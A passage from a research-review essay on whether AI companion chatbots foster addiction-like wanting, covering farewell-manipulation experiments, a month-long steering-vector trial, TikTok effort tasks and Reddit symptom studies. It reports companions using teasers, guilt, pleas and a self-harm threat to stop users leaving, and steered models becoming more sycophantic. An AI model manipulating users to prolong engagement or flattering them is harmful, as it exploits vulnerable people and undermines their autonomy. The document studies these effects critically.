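| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon to leave | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

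All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, and the teaser was by far the most effective. It was also the only one that didn't affect any of the measured risks to the company, which included bad word of mouth and support for suing it. A company that dropped whatever drew complaints would therefore probably drop the arm-grabbing and keep the teaser. The teaser also resembles the invented companion's trick of breaking off a story midway. But the experiment ended with the conversation, so it can't show whether a teaser brings anyone back the next day.

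### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Statistically, curiosity accounted for part of the teaser's effect on messages, words and time. Anger accounted for part of the increase in messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the increase in time, perhaps because angry people sent quick retorts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

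Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the teaser with the neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The teaser worked equally well after both lengths of chat. After the longer chat, it raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was 57 with the teaser and 58 without it.

The experiment shows that a single sentence can strengthen the pull to continue without making people expect to enjoy it more. This looks like wanting without liking, and the researchers present it as engagement without pleasure, but the questionnaire doesn't quite support that reading. They asked people whether they had thought it *would be* fun or pleasant to continue, which measures the pleasure people expected rather than the pleasure they went on to have. Curiosity and expected enjoyment were also closely correlated across individuals, at 0.74.

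Sensitization lasts, whereas curiosity about an unfinished sentence may well disappear once the sentence is finished. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so the participants hadn't decided to leave on their own. And much of the extra chatting was an attempt to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone wrote back after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was being polite. One participant refused to stay but offered to talk again after eight in the evening.

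People also have some defence against the teaser. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a talk with the same title as the paper, De Freitas (2026) reported that curiosity held people less when they sensed an intent to manipulate them. Someone who sees the same teaser every evening might therefore learn to ignore it, which would be the opposite of sensitization.

### Breaking up with a companion

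Some companions also try to stop users from leaving for good. A possessive companion on Character.AI threatened to kill itself when one of Chen and Hiniker's participants tried to end their relationship. Another user had based that companion on a possessive character from a book, so the threat may owe more to the character than to the company's training of the model. Other pleas appear on the app's own screens. Character.AI's warning to people deleting their account mentioned "the love that we shared", and according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*, an app called Cute AI made users who wanted to leave choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

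Seven of the 16 participants broke up with their companion, and five went back. One woman said she couldn't stay away for more than a few days and compared it to taking drugs. A man returned after about a year. This resembles relapse long after withdrawal has passed, but he blamed loneliness and thought he would need his companions less if he had a partner or a busier social life. Participants did not rate their wanting and enjoyment separately over time, so these returns fit sensitization, relief and ordinary attachment about equally well.

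### Warmth and memory that users value

Most of the 16 people thought their relationship had been good for them. One man, who is autistic, used his companions to get through meltdowns between therapy sessions. A woman with depression and anxiety said hers prompted her to take her medication more regularly. People can value these benefits on reflection, and the companions' warmth is part of what produces them. Such reports still need careful interpretation, because another man counted giving up both his medication and his therapy as a benefit.

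Failures of chatbot memory also caused some of these users' conflicts and break-ups. One man stopped confiding in his companion because he had to explain everything again each time. Several users were hurt when a chatbot reminded them that it was an AI, a measure meant to discourage addictive use. Joshi and colleagues accept that some users welcome emotional features, and object mainly to having them on by default. De Freitas, who led the farewell experiments, thinks attachment science best explains these bonds, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*.

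The woman who shut her phone in a drawer credits her companion with giving her the confidence to make friends at college, but she also said she would have liked the company to help her use the companion less.

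## What a month of daily conversations did to users

Chen and Hiniker interviewed people who were already attached to a companion. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues instead studied ordinary adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They built a chatbot whose friendliness they could turn up or down, had people talk to it every weekday for four weeks, and tracked enjoyment and attachment separately. Their trial comes closer than any other to testing for a split between wanting and liking. It lasted as long as the trial of 981 people that Fang, Liu and colleagues reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

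### A dial for friendliness

A developer can make a chatbot friendlier by putting "be warm" in its instructions, but a user may then talk it out of the role. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on long lists of numbers called activations. A *steering vector* is one more list of numbers, which the researchers add at a single layer:

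new activations = old activations + λ · v.

Here *v* is the vector and λ (lambda) is the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. Positive doses make it relationship-seeking, so it jokes, claims feelings and experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in their life. Negative doses make it relationship-avoiding, so it is cold and formal.

To find *v*, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. For each pair, define

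G(v) = log [P_v(seeking) / P_0(seeking)] − log [P_v(avoiding) / P_0(avoiding)],

where P_0 is the probability that the unsteered model gives to a reply and P_v is its probability once the vector is added. G is positive when the vector tilts the model toward the seeking reply. Training looks for the *v* that makes G high when the researchers add the vector and low when they subtract it. Formally, it minimises the average of −log σ(d · β · G(d·v)), where *d* is +1 or −1 at random, β is 0.1, and σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the standard reward model.

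In a check with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent. Strong steering was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, strongly steered versions shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models given only written instructions shifted by about four points. The unsteered model also changed its manner when asked, so the main comparison leaves out λ = 0 and compares positive values of λ with negative ones.

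The vector changed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as well as friendliness. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used only values of λ between −1 and 1, but its friendlier models very probably agreed with people more, and the trial can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of agreement.

### What chance decided

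The trial ran between April and June 2025. Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. Chance decided three things for each person:

- the dose, which was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people at each;
- the topic, which was either personal matters such as health and relationships or debates about UK policy;
- whether the model received summaries of earlier conversations.

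Participants then picked a subject from a menu of 25 and talked for five to ten minutes.

Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the AI. Dose, topic and memory were randomly assigned within this group too, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Comparisons between one conversation and a month of them therefore provide weaker evidence than comparisons between doses. The trial also had no group that spent the month talking to a person, and no group that received no intervention.

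The researchers paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, so attendance is weak evidence of wanting. Dropout did not differ between the randomised groups. The useful evidence comes from the questionnaires, which used scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | What participants rated | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | Boring to engaging, after each conversation | +5.4 |
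| Likeability | Dislike to like, after each conversation | +7.4 |
| Helpfulness | Unhelpful to helpful, after each conversation | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected and understood, weekly | +10.3 |
| Reliance | Wishing to talk between sessions, and using the AI's advice or information, weekly | +2.7 |
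| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts, weekly | +2.5 |
| Future companionship | Likelihood of seeking AI companionship, at the start and end | +5.8 |

### How the early lead shrank

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the relationship-avoiding models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. The rest came from the relationship-seeking models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month.

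Helpfulness showed no such pattern. People found the two kinds of model equally helpful, and their judgement changed little over the month. This is the closest the trial came to measuring how much people valued the models, though a person can find a chatbot helpful without thinking it worth ten minutes a day.

Emotional topics had an effect somewhat like that of a friendly manner. They made the first conversation 2.7 points more engaging than a political one, but the advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session and was too small to detect over the whole month. Participants also rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful. Memory had no effect on any of these ratings, although participants noticed it easily. They thought the relationship-seeking models remembered them better, even when those models had no memory.

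The shrinking lead matters for training because developers usually collect approval after a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such early preferences overestimate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking behaviour. A developer who measured engagingness on the first day would have found a lead nearly three times as large as on the last day.

The relationship-seeking models led in the early ratings and were still ahead at the twentieth session. In the example of the two invented assistants, by contrast, the hooking assistant's ratings eventually fell below the plain one's. If the trial's two trend lines had stayed straight, they would have crossed after about 11 more sessions, but the decline may well level off, and the trial collected no further ratings.

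### Sadness, intentions and goodbyes

The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how far they agreed with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This is a doubtful measure of wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense, but it changed differently from enjoyment. Agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across the trial, and faster at higher doses. The fitted slopes are about 2.5 points a week at λ = 1 and 1.3 at λ = −1.

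Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. If repeated use had built up the wanting, it would probably have grown through the middle of the month as well. The late jump looks more like ordinary sadness at parting, which people can also feel when a holiday course ends.

Perceived understanding was much higher with relationship-seeking models, but it declined over the month. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships, while connection and understanding deepen. They are concerned because attachment grew while enjoyment and the sense of being understood declined.

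People who had talked to relationship-seeking models also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points after adjusting for their initial answers. Emotional topics had a larger effect, 7.5 points. Among people who had only one conversation, neither dose nor topic made a clear difference a month later, so repetition probably matters. Feeling sadder at the weekly endings correlated with stronger intentions to seek companionship, but people who were already drawn to AI companions may score high on both.

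People don't always act on their stated intentions, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Participants were paid a fixed amount, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, but 44% still did it. They had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9), which suggests that the choice reflects some attachment.

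On this test, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not clearly differ on average (p = 0.387). Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking models, but also fairly common with the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative toward it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other models. Some may have hoped for a warmer farewell, and others were perhaps just being polite, as many people were in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

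The odds that a user said goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues call this "twice as likely", which overstates the difference. If 44% of users said goodbye after a month, doubled odds would mean that about 28% did so after one conversation. The trial also did not randomise this comparison. Its one behavioural measure is therefore weaker evidence that wanting grew than its questionnaires are.

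### The pull of a moderate dose

Engagingness, attachment, the sense that the AI was a friend and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, the strongest dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. The pattern also differs from most addictions, in which a larger dose usually deepens dependence.

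Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a dose of 0.5, so a developer who tuned a chatbot only for how much people liked it would end up close to the point of strongest attachment. Commercial models may not be far from that point. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.27. But the trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could be some way from 0.5, and a commercial model that matches the steered Llama on one automated score wouldn't necessarily affect people in the same way.

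### No gain in wellbeing

Relationship-seeking models made no detectable difference to users' emotional or social health, which makes the growing attachment harder to defend. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, narrow enough to rule out all but a very small effect.

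This compares a friendly chatbot with an unfriendly one, not with having no chatbot. The single-conversation group allows a rough comparison with having no chatbot. People who spent a month on emotional topics ended up doing about as well as those who had talked once, and people who spent it debating policy ended up doing somewhat better. The abstract's statement that extensive use brought no discernible benefit is hard to reconcile with the policy debaters' results, unless their advantage comes from some other difference between the two studies.

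In the month-long trial, which assigned topics at random, emotional conversations left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off than political ones. Kirk and colleagues interpreted this as a missed opportunity rather than direct harm. The conversations briefly lifted people's mood. Relationship-seeking models left people 2.5 points more positive than relationship-avoiding ones, but this benefit also wore off with repetition.

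### Four patterns of change

In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, presents evidence of "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. To see how many participants fit this pattern, Kirk and colleagues estimated each person's trends in liking (likeability and engagingness) and wanting (separation distress), then grouped people by whether each trend went up or down.

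| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. That percentage means little without a comparison to chance. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would show both (0.682 × 0.411). The actual share was lower because liking and wanting mostly moved together.

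The method also tends to classify wanting as rising. Each person gave at most four weekly ratings of separation distress, and with so little data the statistical model pulls individual trends toward the average, which was upward. Someone whose ratings hardly changed could easily count as wanting the AI more over time.

Differences between the randomised groups are better evidence. Kirk and colleagues express them as a *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology:

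number needed to harm = 1 / (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group).

For every 23 people exposed to relationship-seeking models rather than relationship-avoiding ones, one additional person showed rising wanting and falling liking. Together with the reported odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people showed the pattern with relationship-seeking models and about 21% with relationship-avoiding ones. Most of the people who showed it with a relationship-seeking model would apparently have shown it with a relationship-avoiding one too. Emotional topics also led to one additional case for every 23 people, compared with political topics. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics, there was one additional case for every 11 people compared with those who had neither, or roughly 27% against 18%.

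"Harm" here means a pattern of ratings, not an injury. The result for relationship-seeking alone is fragile, because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.05 in a two-sided one. The evidence for the combined result is stronger (p = 0.002). But enjoyment of relationship-seeking models fell on average while enjoyment of relationship-avoiding models rose, so more users of the relationship-seeking models would be in the bottom row of the table even if the dose had no effect on their wanting.

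### Texting a stranger instead

A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) included a comparison with human texting partners, which the study by Kirk and colleagues lacked. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

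Loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a person, compared with about 2% in both of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. As in the month-long trial, the chatbot improved how people felt at the time but not the longer-term measure.

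Whether the students kept up the routine afterwards is more relevant to wanting. Those paired with a human stranger were the most likely to continue. Those with the chatbot were less likely to, even though it expressed more empathy than the strangers did, and those with a journal were the least likely. This is some evidence against strong wanting for the chatbot after two weeks, but a human partner can also send the first message, which gives a student a reason to reply that has nothing to do with wanting.

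*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on these relationships, raises two other problems with the comparison. The human partners had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The review also cites a six-week study in which the wellbeing of college students who used a wellness companion improved relative to that of students without the app. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot could be better than nothing but worse than a person.

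### People who already had a companion

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied people who already used companion apps, which neither trial had set out to do. They surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI about their own companions, then had 110 of them talk to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, remembered earlier sessions and had only brief instructions to listen and respond. After each session, participants rated it on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion.

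At first, participants rated the new chatbot much like their own, probably because they carried over their expectations. The gap widened on 16 of the 22 measures in the second week, then mostly narrowed in the third and fourth. Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship can develop within a few conversations. Their fitted curves suggest that two to four more sessions would close most of the remaining gaps, but four data points are weak support for that projection. Only 84 people completed the fourth week, and if those who disliked the chatbot left, average ratings would have recovered without anyone growing fonder of it.

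One of the measures, which includes the statement "I find myself feeling an urge to use my AI companion more and more", comes close to measuring wanting. On a seven-point scale, the new chatbot scored 0.16 points below people's own companions in the first week, 0.47 below in the second and 0.39 below in the fourth. The urge to use it more therefore did not build up over the month, even as feelings of attachment recovered after dipping. Four short sessions may be too few to produce an urge, and without a comparison group it is hard to know what caused any of the changes.

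Longer studies have had to rely on surveys. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a similar 12-month survey, in which 979 of 2,149 people completed all four rounds. Loneliness can lead people to use chatbots as well as result from using them, and surveys can only partly separate these effects, even when they track the same people.

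*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. Of those 439 people, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether, either because they had managed to quit or because they had lost interest. The other 743 never replied, so we don't know how many of them had also stopped.

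## Whether the effect is sensitization or something else

In the month-long trial, people's enjoyment of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell while their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose. Sensitization could produce that pattern, but so could several more ordinary processes. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through that sadness. They took no brain measurements and did not test whether a cue, such as a notification, made people crave a conversation. Robinson and Berridge's theory is mostly about such bursts of wanting in response to cues, so the trial did not test its central prediction.

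### Ordinary explanations for the trial's results

Much of the fall in enjoyment is probably novelty wearing off. A chatbot that jokes and confides has more novelty to lose than a cold, formal one. The loss of novelty can't explain why people became sadder, but their sadness may have a different cause from the fall in enjoyment.

Most of the rise came in the final week, so the most likely cause is that the study was ending. Before that, people who said they were sad faced only a weekend without the chatbot. In the final week they were losing it for good, so the question no longer meant the same thing. Some may also have been sorry to lose the routine or the pay.

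Sadness rose somewhat faster with friendlier models, which also fits ordinary attachment, since people miss a warm companion more than a cold one. But closeness did not grow along with the sadness. Participants rated the relationship-seeking models about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and this difference was in place by the end of the first week and then held steady. So attachment may explain why some people were sadder than others, and the approaching end may explain why the sadness grew.

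Relief of loneliness is harder to rule out. The relationship-seeking models brought no lasting relief that the trial could detect, but they temporarily lifted people's mood, which is a good reason to come back. People who discussed emotional topics also relied on the AI more than those who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The reliance measure included wishing to talk to the AI about problems between sessions, which is closer to wanting than sadness is. But the researchers combined that wish with a question about using the AI's advice, so the growing gap may just mean that people who spent a month discussing their problems with a chatbot found it useful.

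The trial provides very little evidence about habit. The researchers scheduled and paid for the sessions, so nobody could open the chatbot absentmindedly.

Politeness could account for many of the goodbyes at the end. Kirk and colleagues considered this and found that friendlier models increased goodbyes after a month of conversations but not after a single conversation. This only partly answers the objection, because leaving without a word is ruder after twenty conversations than after the first.

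Novelty and sadness at losing access together explain most of the trial's results. Sensitization may have occurred in some participants, but it is not needed to explain any of the results.

### What measurement noise would produce

Kirk and colleagues put 23.0% of participants in the group whose wanting rose while their liking fell. Suppose that nobody's wanting or liking had really changed, and every apparent trend was measurement error. Each trend would then be equally likely to point up or down, and the share in this group would be

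0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

The observed share is lower than both this and the 28% calculated earlier. A better baseline would come from shuffling the order of each person's ratings many times, recalculating the trends, and counting how many people fall into the group by chance.

The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence, but a fairly small change in liking could produce that too. One additional case for every 23 people is a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Among participants whose liking fell, 56% had rising wanting (23.0 / 41.1). If that proportion was the same with both kinds of model, the relationship-seeking models could have produced the whole difference by reducing liking in only about 8 more people per 100 (0.56 × 8 ≈ 4.5).

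### Working for TikTok and Netflix

Researchers can also measure wanting by how hard people will work for something. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) did this with social media in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* In their first experiment, 95 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 visited a laboratory in Cambridge twice, about a week apart, and worked for time on TikTok at one visit and time on Netflix at the other.

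At each visit, participants received 64 offers. If they accepted one, they had to click a mouse at 30 to 90% of their own top speed for 8 to 17 seconds to earn between two and five points. If they refused, they waited for the same length of time and received one point. The researchers told them that more points would earn them more time on the app during a ten-minute break, with the rest spent reading magazines. In fact, everyone got the same amount of time on the app, and they rated how pleasant it was three times during the break.

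The researchers then fitted a model of each person's choices. In the version that predicted best, an offer with reward *R* and effort *E* has the value

V = β_R · R − β_E · E²,

and the chance that the person accepts it is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + V)).

The two β numbers describe how much the person cares about points and effort. The third number, α, is the *acceptance bias*, a general readiness to work for the reward whatever the terms. If an offer's value is zero, someone with α = 0 accepts half the time and someone with α = 1 accepts about 73% of the time. Gunschera and colleagues treat this bias as their measure of wanting.

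In the second experiment, 235 people took part online, of whom 122 agreed that they felt addicted to TikTok and 113 disagreed. Everyone worked for ordinary TikTok in one block and for a grey, silent version in the other. People and animals should work less for a reward that has lost its appeal, but those that are addicted often keep working for it.

| Comparison | Wanting (acceptance bias) | Liking (pleasantness during use) |
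|---|---|---|
| TikTok and Netflix | No clear difference | Lower for TikTok |
| Normal and degraded TikTok | No difference | Much lower for degraded TikTok |
| People who felt addicted and people who didn't | No clear difference | Higher for normal TikTok in those who felt addicted |

The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok than for Netflix because people liked TikTok less. Incentive sensitization would predict that they wanted it more, and they didn't. The gap was no larger in people who felt addicted, and neither experiment found a correlation between it and scores on the most widely used questionnaire for social media addiction. People who felt addicted were also no more willing to keep working for the degraded version. If anything, their willingness fell more than other people's.

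Gunschera and colleagues conclude that problematic TikTok use probably does not result from the process that Robinson and Berridge describe. The results do count against the theory here, but the measure may be too blunt to support such a firm conclusion. Removing colour and sound made TikTok much less pleasant but did not change the acceptance bias. This could mean that wanting was independent of liking in everyone, including people who did not feel addicted. The bias is at least as likely to reflect something else, such as a preference for clicking over sitting idle. It is also defined as the part of a choice that does not depend on how much reward is on offer, so it would miss a stronger pull toward TikTok if that pull made people care more about the points.

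The comparison between groups was also inconclusive. The data were only about 1.5 times as likely if the groups had equal wanting as if they differed, and the estimate was compatible with a difference of up to 0.4 standard deviations. Netflix is a doubtful baseline because it also works hard to keep people watching. Sensitization is a change over time, but the experiments compared people at only one time.

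A study of abstinence also gives some evidence against sensitization. In *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2023), 51 moderate to heavy users cut their social media use sharply for a week. Their desire to use it did not rise, either in self-reports or on indirect measures. A week may be too short to detect sensitization, though, since some signs of it in rats appear only about a month after the last dose.

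These experiments didn't involve chatbots, so they can't show that chatbots don't sensitize their users. They do make the analogy with drugs less convincing, because the expected increase in wanting did not appear even with TikTok, which many people regard as the most addictive social media platform. They also show that a change in liking alone can open a gap between wanting and liking, as may have happened in the month-long trial.

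### Addiction symptoms in users' posts

Other researchers have looked for addiction in what chatbot users write about themselves. Most use a list by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who holds that behavioural addictions have six components. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (he calls this salience), changes their mood, is needed in growing amounts, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and draws the person back after attempts to quit.

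Shen and colleagues found symptoms in 197 of their 334 Reddit entries. Salience appeared in 55% of these, conflict in 32%, relapse in 23% and withdrawal in 19%. They don't list tolerance, meaning use in growing amounts, as a symptom. Three people coded the entries and agreed well. But the researchers had searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and kept only posts in which people described their own addiction. The percentages therefore describe people who already thought they had a problem, and can't show how common such problems are.

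*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, based on 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. A language model extracted 8,207 interactions between users and AI companions from these posts and labeled each one for signs of addiction. On a small sample, its labels for these signs agreed with human labels 80% of the time. Mood changes were the most common sign. Disruption of daily life appeared most often with companions that acted as coaches, in 25% of those interactions, which is surprising if romance and warmth are the main danger.

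This coding is very broad. One user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and was then blushing and distracted at work, which counted as two signs of addiction but could equally describe someone with a crush. The researchers also renamed tolerance "attachment to chatbot", so ordinary attachment can count as a symptom. *Frictionless Love* does not follow users over time, and the researchers say they inferred the signs from posts and diagnosed nobody. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views of AI dependence, cites another Reddit analysis, by Zhu, Coifman and Jin, which links personalisation to emotional dependence.

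Even when symptoms are coded carefully, the same symptom can have many causes. A person in love thinks constantly about someone, a bereaved person is distressed by an absence, and a lonely person may return to a source of comfort after swearing off it. The TikTok experiments give this concern some support, because a questionnaire built on Griffiths's six components had no detectable relation to any of the measures the researchers derived from addiction theory.

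Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to the idea of ChatGPT addiction in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. They see no robust evidence of the harm and loss of control that would justify the label, although at least four questionnaires, all modelled on the criteria for drug problems, are meant to measure such an addiction. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) adds that most such questionnaires assume that using these systems leads to addiction. Shen and colleagues reply that the posts they studied contain concrete cases of harm, and some clearly do, such as those describing users who neglected their schoolwork. These cases show that some users are suffering, but they don't identify what keeps them using the chatbot.

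Of 19 Reddit users who tried to stop using the chatbot by replacing it with hobbies or similar pastimes, such as writing stories or role-playing with other people, 18 found it helpful. Simply trying to break the habit helped 13 and did not help 15. If another source of stories removes the urge, the person may have wanted stories more than the chatbot, whereas sensitized wanting should be harder to redirect. The samples are small, however, and people whose substitute worked may be more likely to post about it.

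Surveys have not filled the gap. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all were surveys, most measured people only once, and the questionnaires often did not match the problem the researchers said they were studying.

### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive trial would let people use a chatbot as much or as little as they liked, without paying them to talk. Chance would give each participant a relationship-seeking chatbot, a plain one or a human texting partner for three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need

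2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

people in each group, about as many as Kirk and colleagues had at each dose.

The researchers would measure wanting, liking and valuing separately and repeatedly. Participants would work for minutes of conversation in an effort task, rate their enjoyment while they were talking, and judge each week whether the conversations had been worth the time. The researchers would first have to test the effort task on smokers who have gone a day without cigarettes. If these smokers don't work harder for a cigarette, the task can't detect wanting.

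To test responses to cues, the app would play one tone just before the chatbot's messages and a different tone at unrelated times. Every few weeks, the researchers would play both during the effort task. Ordinary learning would produce some extra effort after the message tone. If the effect is sensitization, that extra effort should keep growing while enjoyment doesn't, and it should survive a long break. Half the participants would therefore lose access for a month, knowing when it would return. The final end date would vary from person to person, so that a jump in sadness just before it would reveal the effect of losing access.

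| Explanation | After a month's break | What should make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitization | The tone still sets off strong wanting, with no matching rise in enjoyment | Very little, for months |
| Novelty wearing off | Enjoyment partly recovers, but wanting is no stronger | A new character or style |
| Habit | Few people resume without a reminder | An extra step before the app opens |
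| Politeness | People choose not to return when they can choose privately | Privacy from the chatbot |
| Ordinary attachment | People miss their own companion and enjoy having it back | Swapping it for an equally friendly stranger |
| Relief of loneliness | Wanting rises and falls with loneliness | Human company |
| Sadness at losing access | Sadness fades once access returns | Moving the end date |

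Attachment would be the hardest to distinguish from sensitization. Someone who still wants their companion after a month without it, enjoys its return and thinks the time with it is well spent is probably attached. Sensitization fits much better if they work harder for it than before, don't enjoy it any more than they did and think it's a waste of time. People will often be somewhere in between.

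Averages could also hide the effect, since the theory predicts that only a vulnerable minority will become sensitized. The researchers would need to say in advance how they would look for that minority, for instance by comparing the most affected tenth of each group. They could also scan some participants before and after the three months to see whether the message tone triggered more dopamine release the second time. Unlike the gambling scans, these scans could show whether the activity had caused the difference.

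The trial would be ethically difficult because it would try to cause the harm it studies. Researchers could use only behaviour that commercial chatbots already show, and stop when a participant is in trouble. They would probably also exclude the people at greatest risk, who are the most likely to show an effect according to the theory. A negative result would then be reassuring about most users but provide little evidence about the most vulnerable.

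### What would remain true without sensitization

An AI system can cultivate a want in its users without sensitizing it. In the month-long trial, people randomly assigned to a relationship-seeking model ended the month more inclined to seek AI companionship. The model's behaviour therefore changed what people said they wanted, whether through attachment, relief or some other process. Even without sensitization, early ratings would still overstate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot later, and the lack of any detectable gain in wellbeing would still need explaining. A return visit would also be ambiguous, because people come back out of habit and loneliness as well as craving.

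If the effect is not sensitization, the more alarming predictions would lose most of their support. Sensitization implies that heavy use could leave a person wanting to use the system for months after they stop, and that an old notification sound could trigger that wanting again. Wanting that comes from loneliness or boredom should weaken when the person's life improves.

The best way to help a user also depends on whether the effect is sensitization. Gunschera and colleagues warn that treatments borrowed from drug addiction, such as abstinence, may not work if the mechanism is different. Someone who opens the app out of habit might only need to move it off their home screen, while a lonely person who quits would lose the relief it gave them and still be lonely.

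## Training on users' approval

Developers can strengthen a user's desire to use a chatbot without knowing whether that desire comes from craving, attachment or loneliness. They only have to train the chatbot on a signal that rewards whatever strengthens the desire, and the signal they use most is users' approval.

The main studies of approval training show how it changes a chatbot, but none of them measured sensitization. Related experiments show how a chatbot that agrees with people affects how much they say they want to use it again.

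### What a reaction records

Users usually give a thumbs-up or a heart, or choose between two answers, before they have acted on the answer. Someone who asks how to handle a quarrel with their sister can rate the advice at once, but they only find out whether it was good when they next see her, and they may never go back to change the rating. Ratings also miss slow effects, such as the decline in the friendly models' appeal over the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

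People also tend to react at particular moments. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on Meta's social chatbots, users often rate the final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so a reward model trained on their ratings favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The reward model may also credit the latest answer for a good mood that began a few messages earlier.

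### Hearts at Meta

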